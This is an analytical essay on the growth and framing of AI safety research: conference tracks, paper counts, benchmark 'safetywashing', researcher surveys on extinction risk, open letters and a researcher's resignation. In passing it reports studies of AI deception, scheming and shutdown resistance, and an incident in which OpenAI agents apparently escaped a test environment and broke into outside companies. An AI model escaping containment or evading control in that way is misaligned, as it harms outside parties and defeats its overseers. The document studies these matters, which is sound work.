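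Defenders of impact statements can also reply that a rule is worthwhile if it makes a few authors reconsider. Suppose a statement takes an hour to write and one author in a hundred improves a project because of it. Each improvement then takes a hundred hours of researchers' time, which is little for preventing the release of a dangerous tool but a lot for adding a sentence about energy use. Nobody has measured the actual rate. The closest evidence is the 76 changed resubmissions, but those authors were responding to a specific objection from a reviewer, which is much harder to ignore than a blank section in a template.

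So the critics are probably right about statements on their own, but the defenders have a better case when it comes to individual ethics review. Timing matters for both. Authors usually write the statement close to the deadline, when the experiments are finished and only the text can easily be changed. The review of music papers suggests collecting statements with the abstracts, a week before the full papers. That would give authors time to write more carefully, but not to redesign a study.

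### AAAI's alignment track

Unlike a conference rule, a track offers authors something they want. Its reviewers are told to treat alignment as a relevant subject, and an accepted paper counts as a full conference paper.

AAAI (2026) is continuing its special track on AI alignment at its February 2027 conference in Montréal. The stated goal is to put these problems "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research". The call for papers covers monitoring and controlling capable systems, overseeing AI that does AI research, and testing models that can tell they are being tested. Reviewers judge whether a paper addresses a problem central to building safe systems aligned with human values, whether it engages with earlier alignment work, how novel it is, and how good its evaluation is. They also give credit for datasets and tools that others can use. Submissions closed in August,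 and authors will get decisions on 30 November 2026.

The track has grown, from 66 papers in the volume for the 2025 conference (AAAI, 2025) to 106 in the volume for 2026 (AAAI, 2026). But the whole conference was growing quickly too. AAAI received nearly 29,000 submissions to its main track for 2026 and reviewed roughly 23,000 of them, nearly twice as many as a year earlier. The extra alignment papers are therefore not evidence that the subject took up a larger share of the conference.

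Some of the accepted papers are directly about technical risk. The 2025 volume includes work on whether an AI assistant will let a person switch it off, and the 2026 volume includes tests of deception and two studies of how people can oversee AI reasoning that they find hard to check. Other papers seem far from the subject, such as 2026 papers on diagnosing melanoma and on how well language models write Chinese essays, and a 2025 paper on exam questions written with AI help.

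One likely cause is that in machine learning, "alignment" also means matching one kind of data to another, such as images to captions. Authors also choose the track themselves, and AAAI does not move papers between tracks, so a chair can only accept or reject a good paper on the wrong subject. The size of the track could therefore mislead anyone who uses it to measure interest in AI risk without reading the titles.

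### What position papers argue for

NeurIPS and ICML have position paper tracks for researchers who have an argument but no new method, since reviewers for the main programme usually expect results. ICML requires the title to state the position and the paper to answer credible opposing views. It waives the impact statement because the paper itself should explain the impact. Researchers can use these tracks to argue that the field should work more on loss of control, but they can also use them to draw attention away from technical risk. For example, one 2025 ICML paper argues that AI safety should prioritise the future of work.

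In August 2026, Yang, Li and Liu published *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks*, an audit of 191 submissions from 2025, 95 to NeurIPS and 96 to ICML. They had a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, read and label each paper three times, and they used the majority label.

| Type of claim | What the paper mainly does | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reformist | Proposes adjusting an existing practice | 143 | 74.9% |
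| Normative | Proposes a direction the field is not pursuing | 33 | 17.3% |
| Descriptive | Describes the state of the field | 11 | 5.8% |
| Predictive | Makes a testable claim about where the field is heading | 4 | 2.1% |

A typical reformist paper argues that a popular test has become too easy and that researchers should evaluate models differently. The auditors give "Machine learning safety should be a mainstream research agenda" as an example of a normative claim. Only one of the 191 papers explicitly stated what observation would undermine its position.

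The model also scored each paper from 0 to 5 on how closely it tied its argument to something concrete, such as an experiment, a dataset or a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models). Yang and colleagues compared these scores with reviewers' ratings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match, −1 when they are opposite and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.04, so papers that tied their arguments more closely to something concrete did not get reliably better ratings.

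This does not show that reviewers ignore evidence. With 191 papers, a correlation of 0.04 is compatible with a true value from about −0.10 to 0.18. The score is also unreliable, since a second language model gave the same score only half the time, and random scoring errors push a correlation towards zero. A strong link between evidence and ratings is unlikely, but a weak one could easily exist.

The labels for type of claim are more trustworthy. One person labelled the papers without seeing the model's labels, and the two sets matched 81 percent of the time. Even if every disputed paper had been wrongly labelled reformist, more than half of the 191 would still be reformist. But with only one checker, there is no way to tell whether the disagreements came from vague categories or from that person's own habits. The audit also covers only publicly visible papers, so it leaves out rejected submissions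 that their authors withdrew. If ambitious proposals are withdrawn more often, the true share of normative papers is higher than 17.3 percent.

Yang and colleagues suggest five reasons why critiques of existing practice dominate:

- A reviewer can check a claim that a benchmark is flawed by running an experiment, but has to guess whether a new direction will pay off.
- Machine learning researchers expect measurements, and nobody can measure a line of research that does not exist yet.
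- A critique adds a clear result to a young researcher's record, whereas a hiring committee may dismiss a proposed direction as speculation.
- Reviewers judge novelty, rigour and significance without guidance on what rigour means for a proposal of this kind.
- Newcomers learn what a position paper looks like from the papers they can see, and so write more of the same.

The audit did not test these explanations, and its ratings fit some of them poorly. Critiques averaged 6.24 on a common ten-point scale, compared with 6.29 for papers proposing new directions, so reviewers do not appear to have preferred critiques. Any pressure probably acts earlier, when authors decide what to write.

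It is also debatable whether the balance is a problem. Yang and colleagues compare the 2025 papers with a handful of older works that changed what researchers did, including "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind current language models. None of these older works is normative by Yang and colleagues' own categories. They accept that the type of claim is a weak guide to influence and put more weight on whether a paper gives others something new to build on, such as a way of measuring a problem. But 46 percent of the audited papers present a measurement study and 17 percent propose an experiment, so whether such papers are scarce depends on how new a measurement has to be. Critics could add that somebody has to show what is wrong with current practice before a new direction makes sense. Yang and colleagues partly agree, but doubt that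 new directions will follow unless organisers ask for them.

They propose four changes. When submitting, authors would label the type of claim they are making and add a sentence on what evidence would undermine it. Reviewers would get separate criteria for critiques and for new directions. The call for papers would state that the organisers particularly want new directions, testable predictions and positions that come with something to build on. Since the ratings show no bias against ambitious papers, separate criteria might change little. The revised call is more promising because it reaches authors before they choose a subject, and the organisers could see within a year or two whether the mix of submissions had changed.

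## How much safety research the main conferences publish

Safety research made up 0.5 percent of the papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted in 2020 and 6.4 percent in 2025. Silva and Oduro (2026) calculated these figures in *Whose Safety?* by classifying 69,290 papers based on their titles and abstracts. In 2025, the conferences accepted 20,160 papers, of which 1,282 were on safety and 1,213 were on AI ethics, which covers harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

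The ten conferences are NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI; three on language processing (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL); and three on ethics and society (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO). Silva and Oduro counted only papers in the main programme, not workshop papers.

| Year | Papers accepted | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021–22 | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
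| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The conferences almost tripled in size, but that explains little of the increase in safety papers. If safety papers had kept their 2020 share, there would have been about 100 of them in 2025.

Safety's lead over ethics is less certain, because it is 69 papers and a few sorting errors could reverse it. The lead is much larger at the seven machine learning and language conferences, with 1,255 papers on safety and 836 on ethics.

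### Sorting 69,290 papers

Silva and Oduro used a language model instead of a keyword search because words like "alignment" are ambiguous. In the first pass, the model put each paper into one of four classes: reliability and explanation, ethics, safety, or everything else. They instructed it to choose ethics or safety when in doubt, because the second pass could remove a paper but not recover one. This left 8,374 papers. In the second pass, a related model rated how central the concern was to each paper, and they dropped papers that raised it only as a side note, leaving 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

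To check the labels, Silva and Oduro ran a different company's model on samples of the papers. The two models agreed on 98 percent of papers in the first pass and 85 percent in the second. Most papers that reached the second pass also passed it, so the models would often have agreed there by chance. Cohen's kappa for that pass, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46. One of the two researchers then judged the disagreements herself. She sided with the study's model in 29 of 34 disagreements about how central the concern was, but in only 12 of 30 from the first pass. Nobody checked papers on which the models agreed, so mistakes they shared would have gone unnoticed. Even so, errors of this size can't explain a rise from 34 papers to 1,282.

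The definition of safety affects the count more. Silva and Oduro count research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. They took this definition largely from the safety policies of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Under their rules for borderline cases, research that explains how models work in general counts as safety, even if it studies a toy model, while research on explaining AI decisions to the people affected counts as ethics. They class research on fooling chatbots as safety, but put research on fooling image classifiers under reliability.

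The last of these rules affects the trend. A researcher who worked on tricking image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2025 would count as having moved into safety, even if her concerns had not changed.

### A count with a wider definition

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from twelve venues for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant matches. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both. By this count, the two fields were almost the same size over 2020–2025, whereas Silva and Oduro found nearly twice as many ethics papers as safety papers.

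The two studies report similar shares of safety research, 2.8 percent of papers for Roytburg and Miller and 3.1 percent for Silva and Oduro, but they mostly count different papers. Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 papers by title across the two studies. Of the 1,882 that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, Silva and Oduro classed only 27 percent, or about 510, as safety, 31 percent as reliability and 32 percent as general machine learning. The main reason is that Roytburg and Miller include all research on robustness, uncertainty and verification. The studies agreed much more on ethics, at 81 percent.

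Anyone who quotes a count of safety papers should therefore say which definition it is based on. The wider count also can't confirm the jump in 2025, because it leaves out that year's NeurIPS and ICML.

### What the papers contain

Three subjects account for 72 percent of the safety papers Silva and Oduro counted. Interpretability has 761 papers, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) has 422, and training models to behave as intended has 398. Only 28 papers are mainly about scheming and deception, tests for dangerous abilities, biological risk, or controlling AI systems that might resist.

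Silva and Oduro conclude that the catastrophes safety researchers cite in public are almost absent from those researchers' conference papers. This is partly fair, but the count gives each paper only one main subject, so it may not show that some interpretability research is meant to help detect deception. The count also leaves out AI companies' own documents, where the companies tend to report tests for dangerous abilities.

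The methods differ sharply between the two fields. A paper can use several methods, so the columns do not add up to 100 percent.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on a model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

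Automated metrics are common in both fields, but safety researchers rarely combine them with evidence from people or from systems in use. These metrics can also be crude. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 percent rely on pass or fail rates and only 36 distinguish between levels of harm. On the others, a model that insults a user once can get the same score as a model that explains once how to make a weapon.

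Only 11 percent of safety abstracts mention harm that AI causes to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of ethics abstracts. Much of this gap arises because Silva and Oduro define ethics research by its concern with such harms and don't count a mention of catastrophic risk alone. An abstract that warned only of human extinction would therefore count as not mentioning harm to people. Still, the figure shows that safety researchers seldom say in their abstracts which groups AI is hurting now.

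### Present harms against catastrophic risk

Silva and Oduro argue that the rise of AI safety has drawn attention away from harms that people already suffer, above all anti-Black racism. They build on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he were all of humanity. In their view, the usual scope of AI safety does the same by settling "whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as bias". They regard anti-Blackness as a catastrophe in its own right, because it was used to justify slavery and colonialism and still leads society to accept Black deaths. They also agree with critics who trace AI safety's intellectual roots to eugenics.

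Silva and Oduro worry that this scope is becoming official. Frontier developers' safety policies describe what the company will do if a model becomes too dangerous in areas such as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Most include no such plan for a model that discriminates on a large scale, though Silva and Oduro name Nvidia and Cohere as exceptions. These policies influence which tests researchers build, and so which research gets funded and published.

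Of the 2,182 safety abstracts, 8 mention race and none mentions Black communities. Among the 254 safety or ethics papers that focus on race, 55 percent appeared at the three ethics conferences, which publish 2.5 percent of all the papers. The sorting rules partly explain this, because they usually classify research on social bias as ethics. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this, so they also recorded the vocabulary of each abstract. Only 3 of the 254 papers use safety vocabulary to describe racial harm.

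Their best examples are papers showing that toxicity filters and alignment training can harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. The researchers presented these findings as ethics research, but it is hard to see why harm caused by a safety measure should not count as a safety problem.

The strongest reply is that extinction would kill everyone, including the people most hurt by present harms, and nobody could undo it. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said in a 2023 interview quoted by Silva and Oduro that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter". The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton likewise said that AI replacing humans was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. On this view, even a fairly small chance of extinction deserves a lot of attention. But the reply holds only if the chance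 is large enough, and researchers disagree about whether it is.

Critics respond that money, talent and attention are limited, so work on speculative risks postpones justice for people AI is harming now. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument.

The conference counts give this argument little support. Ethics papers nearly quadrupled between 2020 and 2025, from 318 to 1,213, and their share of all papers rose slightly. Race-focused ethics papers rose from 17 to 69. At the machine learning and language conferences, ethics made up 4.2 percent of papers in 2025, about the same as its average over the six years. Ethics research might have grown faster without competition from safety, but the counts can't show that. They also don't cover politics, where critics have a better case, as the narrower scope of the 2026 international report suggests.

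Ethics researchers face their own objection, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument. Engineers may find a call for justice or inclusion too vague to act on when they design or train a model.

Some researchers reject the choice between safety and ethics. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of over 45 experts in San Francisco and describes a role in safety work for the communities that AI harms most. Under a definition like that, much of the research Silva and Oduro count as ethics would also be safety research.

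### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller also studied whether safety and ethics researchers write papers together. They linked co-authors among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in their collection. They report that 83.1 percent of links joined two people from the same community. If people in two communities of roughly equal size paired at random, the figure would be about 50 percent.

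The true separation is probably smaller, because 51 percent of these authors matched keywords from both fields, and the calculation appears to omit them or assign them to one side. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 percent of safety researchers' links and 68.2 percent of ethics researchers' links stay within their own community. At those rates, there are about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between the two. Internal links are then 491 of 591, or 83.1 percent, and the total includes no links to or from a third group.

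Distances in the network show a similar but weaker pattern. A safety researcher is within five co-author links of a given ethics researcher in 16.9 percent of cases. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels across the same network, the figure was 21.5 percent.

Safety and ethics researchers are connected mostly through the people with the most co-authors. The best-connected 1 percent, about 46 people, lie on 58 percent of the shortest chains between the two groups. Roytburg and Miller see this as evidence that contact depends on a few brokers, but the figure was still 52.9 percent with the safety and ethics labels shuffled. Prolific authors connect everyone in a co-authorship network, so most of this concentration isn't due to a split between safety and ethics.

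Different conferences explain only a small part of the divide between safety and ethics research. Silva and Oduro found 97 percent of safety papers and 66 percent of ethics papers at the machine learning and language conferences, so many researchers from both communities already attend the same events. Roytburg and Miller want organisers to create joint tracks, use reviewers from both fields and introduce shared tests. One test might check whether a model both resists attacks and treats demographic groups fairly.

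### Safetywashing

More safety papers are useful only if the research makes AI safer than it would otherwise have been. Ren, Basart and colleagues, many of whom worked at CAIS, warned in *Safetywashing* (2024) that researchers and companies can pass off general improvements in AI as progress on safety.

They tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from general capability:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning, and rescaled each test to have the same average and spread.
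2. They gave each model a capability score, w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂, where each z is a rescaled test score and the weights w are those that best separate the models. This single score captured about 71 percent of the variation between models.
3. For each safety benchmark, they calculated the rank correlation between the models' capability scores and their safety scores.

Capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so developers learn little new from a safety benchmark that correlates about as strongly with those tests. Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 0.4 as low.

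| Benchmark | Subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| GCG | Resisting automated attacks | −0.28 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

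About half the benchmarks mostly tracked capability. A company could train a larger model, get a higher TruthfulQA score and advertise the model as safer. Truthfulness still matters, but a researcher who works on it may add little, because companies will probably improve it anyway. Negative correlations between benchmark scores and capability suggest problems that get worse as models become more capable.

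Sometimes the result depends on the formula. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent sure. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, because it also improves when a model gives more correct answers. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

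Ren and colleagues suggest three reasons capability research gets labelled as safety research. People tend to assume that anything a well-known safety researcher publishes is about safety. Companies want to look responsible, especially when regulators are watching. And researchers who apply for grants describe their work in terms that funders like.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models, running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 48 of which gave usable results. Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models quite differently. Those on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another, although more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

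One of their examples is BBQ, a test of social bias. In one question, a model is told only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ tracked their results on reasoning tests more closely than their results on other bias tests. Companies often report this accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model.

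Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, have similar problems. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a test in which a model judges whether records of agents' behaviour are safe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with how often its warnings are right. Since 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69. Five of the 21 models scored lower, although all of them could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree.

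The link with capability also depended on the measure. Scores on a general knowledge test had a correlation of 0.71 with accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 with the share of safe records a model recognised as safe. Which models appeared safest also varied between tests. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, did best of 18 models on a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, and worst at recognising safe records.

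These studies examine benchmarks, so they don't show how many safety papers relabel capability research. Silva and Oduro filter out some of it by putting general reliability improvements in a separate class. Relabeling is probably most common among the 398 papers on training models to behave as intended, because scores on benchmarks of how much people like a model's answers correlate strongly with capability. Nobody has checked how many of these papers report progress that would have come from more capable models anyway.

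### What caused the growth

Safety papers more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, soon after ChatGPT made language models popular. Over the same years AI companies hired more safety researchers, funders spent more on the subject, and workshops and fellowships multiplied. Because all of this happened at once, the counts alone can't show that any one of these caused the growth, and they don't confirm the large effects estimated for the 2022 events in the CAIS cost-effectiveness model.

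Almost all the growth in safety research between 2020 and 2025 was in work that people can do on existing models. Papers on attacking, defending, constraining and evaluating models went from about 6 to about 770, and interpretability papers from 19 to about 420. About 6 of the 34 safety papers in 2020 dealt with agent foundations, the theory of how an ideal agent would reason and act, and only about 8 did in 2025. This suggests that chatbots contributed to the growth, by giving researchers something to attack and companies a commercial reason to care whether the attacks worked.

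Most of the growth in safety papers probably required language models, but other causes may have contributed. A researcher might have chosen to study a chatbot's safety instead of its speed because of a grant or a workshop. Looking up what the 2025 authors had published before would help separate these explanations. If many had been attacking image classifiers in 2020, a change in the available technology would explain much of the rise. Affiliations would show how many worked for AI companies, and acknowledgements would show who funded the research.

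The growth is also a poor measure of how many researchers fear a catastrophe. A student can write about breaking a chatbot's safeguards because the experiments are cheap and reviewers like the subject. Over the six years, 37 percent of safety abstracts described no harm.

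## Surveys, open letters and researchers as advocates

Whether researchers publish on AI safety doesn't show whether they expect a catastrophe, so somebody has to ask them or wait for them to speak. Anonymous surveys reach people who would never say anything in public, but the results depend on who replies. Open letters show who publicly supports a claim, but the organisers choose the wording. Researchers who resign in protest use their own words and give up a salary, so they are probably sincere, but they may not be typical.

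### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It published the latest edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but the respondents answered in December 2024, before AI agents broke into outside companies in the summer of 2026.

According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey results, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI (another general AI conference), or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10 percent, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

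In every edition of its survey, AI Impacts has asked when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, which it calls high-level machine intelligence. The table gives the year by which respondents, taken together, saw a 50 percent chance of this happening.

| Answers collected | Respondents | 50 percent chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
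| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

When AI Impacts instead asked researchers in 2024 when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098, 56 years later than the date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply. It is hard to see which occupation would be left for people after the earlier date, so at least one of the dates must be a poor guide to what researchers expect. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may contribute.

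### Three ways to ask about extinction

The answers about extinction also depend on the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked each respondent to the 2023 edition one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause or the deadline.

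| Cause and deadline in the question | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems, no deadline | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet respondents asked only about loss of control gave a median twice as high. Naming a specific mechanism may have made the disaster easier to imagine, which is a more likely explanation than chance. If answers in both groups had a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, the 3.2-point gap between the means would arise by chance in fewer than one in a hundred surveys.

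AI Impacts has also asked respondents to divide 100 percent probability among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first edition of the survey, reported a median of 5 percent for the worst outcome, and *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reported the same figure. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reported a median of only 2 percent from a similar 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, which had a response rate of 20 percent.

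AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ* on the surveys that the finding is robust because four different questions in 2023 all produced medians of 5 or 10 percent. This is good evidence that the typical respondent did not consider the risk negligible. But it also means that wording alone can move the median from 5 to 10 percent, so small changes between editions deserve little attention.

The median answer to the general question about AI advances rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in 2024, the latest edition, while the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a few changed answers can move the median a lot. Across all three versions of the question, 51 percent of 1,489 respondents put the risk at 10 percent or more. If about 15 of them had answered 5 percent instead of 10, the overall median would have fallen below 10 percent. It would therefore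 be misleading to say that researchers became twice as worried within a year.

### Who answers, and how much they disagree

Nine out of ten invited researchers did not answer the 2024 survey. If those who put the risk at 10 percent or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up 34 percent of the invited researchers, rather than the 51 percent found among respondents. If they were three times as likely to reply, they would make up 26 percent. Either share would still be thousands of researchers.

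A bias that strong seems unlikely, because the invitations are about AI progress in general, and researchers who expect rapid progress without disaster may be just as keen to answer. In the journal version of the 2023 paper, Grace, Korzekwa and their co-authors also report that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because people with the same job and nationality can hold very different views on extinction.

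Selection can be much stronger when people know the subject in advance. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on AI existential risk. Before the event, the average attendee put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5 percent, about three times the average among the researchers in 2023. The question and answer format also differed slightly, but people who choose to attend such an event are clearly not a random sample.

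AI Impacts thinks its sample probably contains too few researchers from frontier developers, which now publish less at the venues the sample is drawn from. These researchers know the most about the newest models. Nobody knows whether including more of them would raise or lower the average.

The respondents also disagree widely. A quarter of them put the risk at 1 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 25 percent or more. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania concludes from this spread that the field can't agree on anything, so non-experts have no consensus to defer to. He is right that there is no consensus on the probability, but a legislator may not need one, because regulators would not accept even a 1 percent chance that any other technology would kill everyone. The disagreement matters more for deciding how much to sacrifice to reduce the risk.

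One reason for the disagreement may be that many AI researchers have never studied the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed roughly 110 people and found that those least worried about catastrophe also tended to be the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. The arguments may persuade people who read them, or it may be that only people who are already worried bother to read them.

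Estimates of extinction risk also don't translate directly into support for a policy. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic, 34 percent chose faster than now, 29 percent the current pace and 34 percent slower. They agreed much more about research, with 72 percent wanting more work on AI safety. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, reports 68 percent support for this in 2019, compared with 47 percent in the first AI Impacts survey. The 2019 survey defined safety broadly, as making systems more robust, trustworthy and faithful to the operator's intentions, so someone who dismisses the risk of extinction could easily agree.

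Most researchers also worry more about other risks than about extinction. In the 2024 edition, 83 percent considered the spread of false information through AI a substantial or extreme concern, while 46 percent said the same about a powerful AI system with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. The findings are compatible, because a researcher can see a 10 percent chance of disaster in the distant future and still worry more about deepfakes now.

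### Three open letters

Survey respondents are anonymous, so a senator can't call one as a witness. People sign open letters by name, and organisers have to decide how much to ask of them, which varied across the three best-known letters about AI risk.

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Over 30,000 people, many from outside AI | Hundreds of researchers and public figures, including heads of AI companies | 1,134 employees of AI companies on the first day |
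| Request | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Treat extinction risk as a global priority | US government help in building tools to slow AI development if necessary |
| What followed | No leading developer paused | Governments discussed the risk at Bletchley Park that November | OpenAI endorsed it as a company |

The Future of Life Institute organised the pause letter, which also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not stop quickly. Bengio, Russell and Musk signed it. Because the request was specific, it was clear within weeks that the companies had ignored it. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, that July. The letter got a great deal of press coverage, but a demand for an immediate halt was unlikely to win support from the people who would have to carry it out.

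CAIS took the opposite approach two months later with a statement of just 22 words, which International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reprints. It called for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority" alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Because the statement contains no policy, people who disagreed about legislation could sign it, but a company could also sign it and change nothing. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their support made it hard to dismiss the concern as a fringe view, and campaigners still bring the statement to meetings with lawmakers. It may have helped to put extinction on the agenda at Bletchley, but ministers had also watched ChatGPT spread around the world, so the statement's own effect is unclear.

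"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside companies. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), every signatory worked for a company building frontier models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, and by 2 August it had 1,324 signatories (Willison, 2026). Its central complaint was that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data*).

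The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, a weaker request than a slowdown. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports this accurately, but Information Age wrote that the researchers had "begged the US government to slow down AI development". Someone who opposes any pause today could reasonably have signed the letter in case one is needed later, and would then see newspapers describe her as supporting a pause.

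The letter is addressed to government because a company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks the companies exaggerate this problem and could simply stop, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on company insiders.

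The number of signatures is hard to interpret because the organisers have not said how many employees they asked. A signature also reveals less about a person's convictions when their employer agrees with the letter. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reprints OpenAI's endorsement, which says that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it, so OpenAI engineers who signed were not defying their managers. The letter is good evidence that support for such tools extends well beyond safety teams, but weak evidence of how much the signatories would give up to get them.

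### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic and explained why on X. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) recorded 24.1 million views of the post within two days.

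Coxon's job qualified him to make some of his claims better than others. He could directly observe what colleagues said in private and whether they felt they were in a race. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes him as saying that people at Anthropic call the next year or two "crunch time". But the claim that a future system could kill everyone is a forecast, which nobody can check by working on pretraining. Coxon told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction. His posts included no new test results or internal documents, but they became important because they revealed what his colleagues believed.

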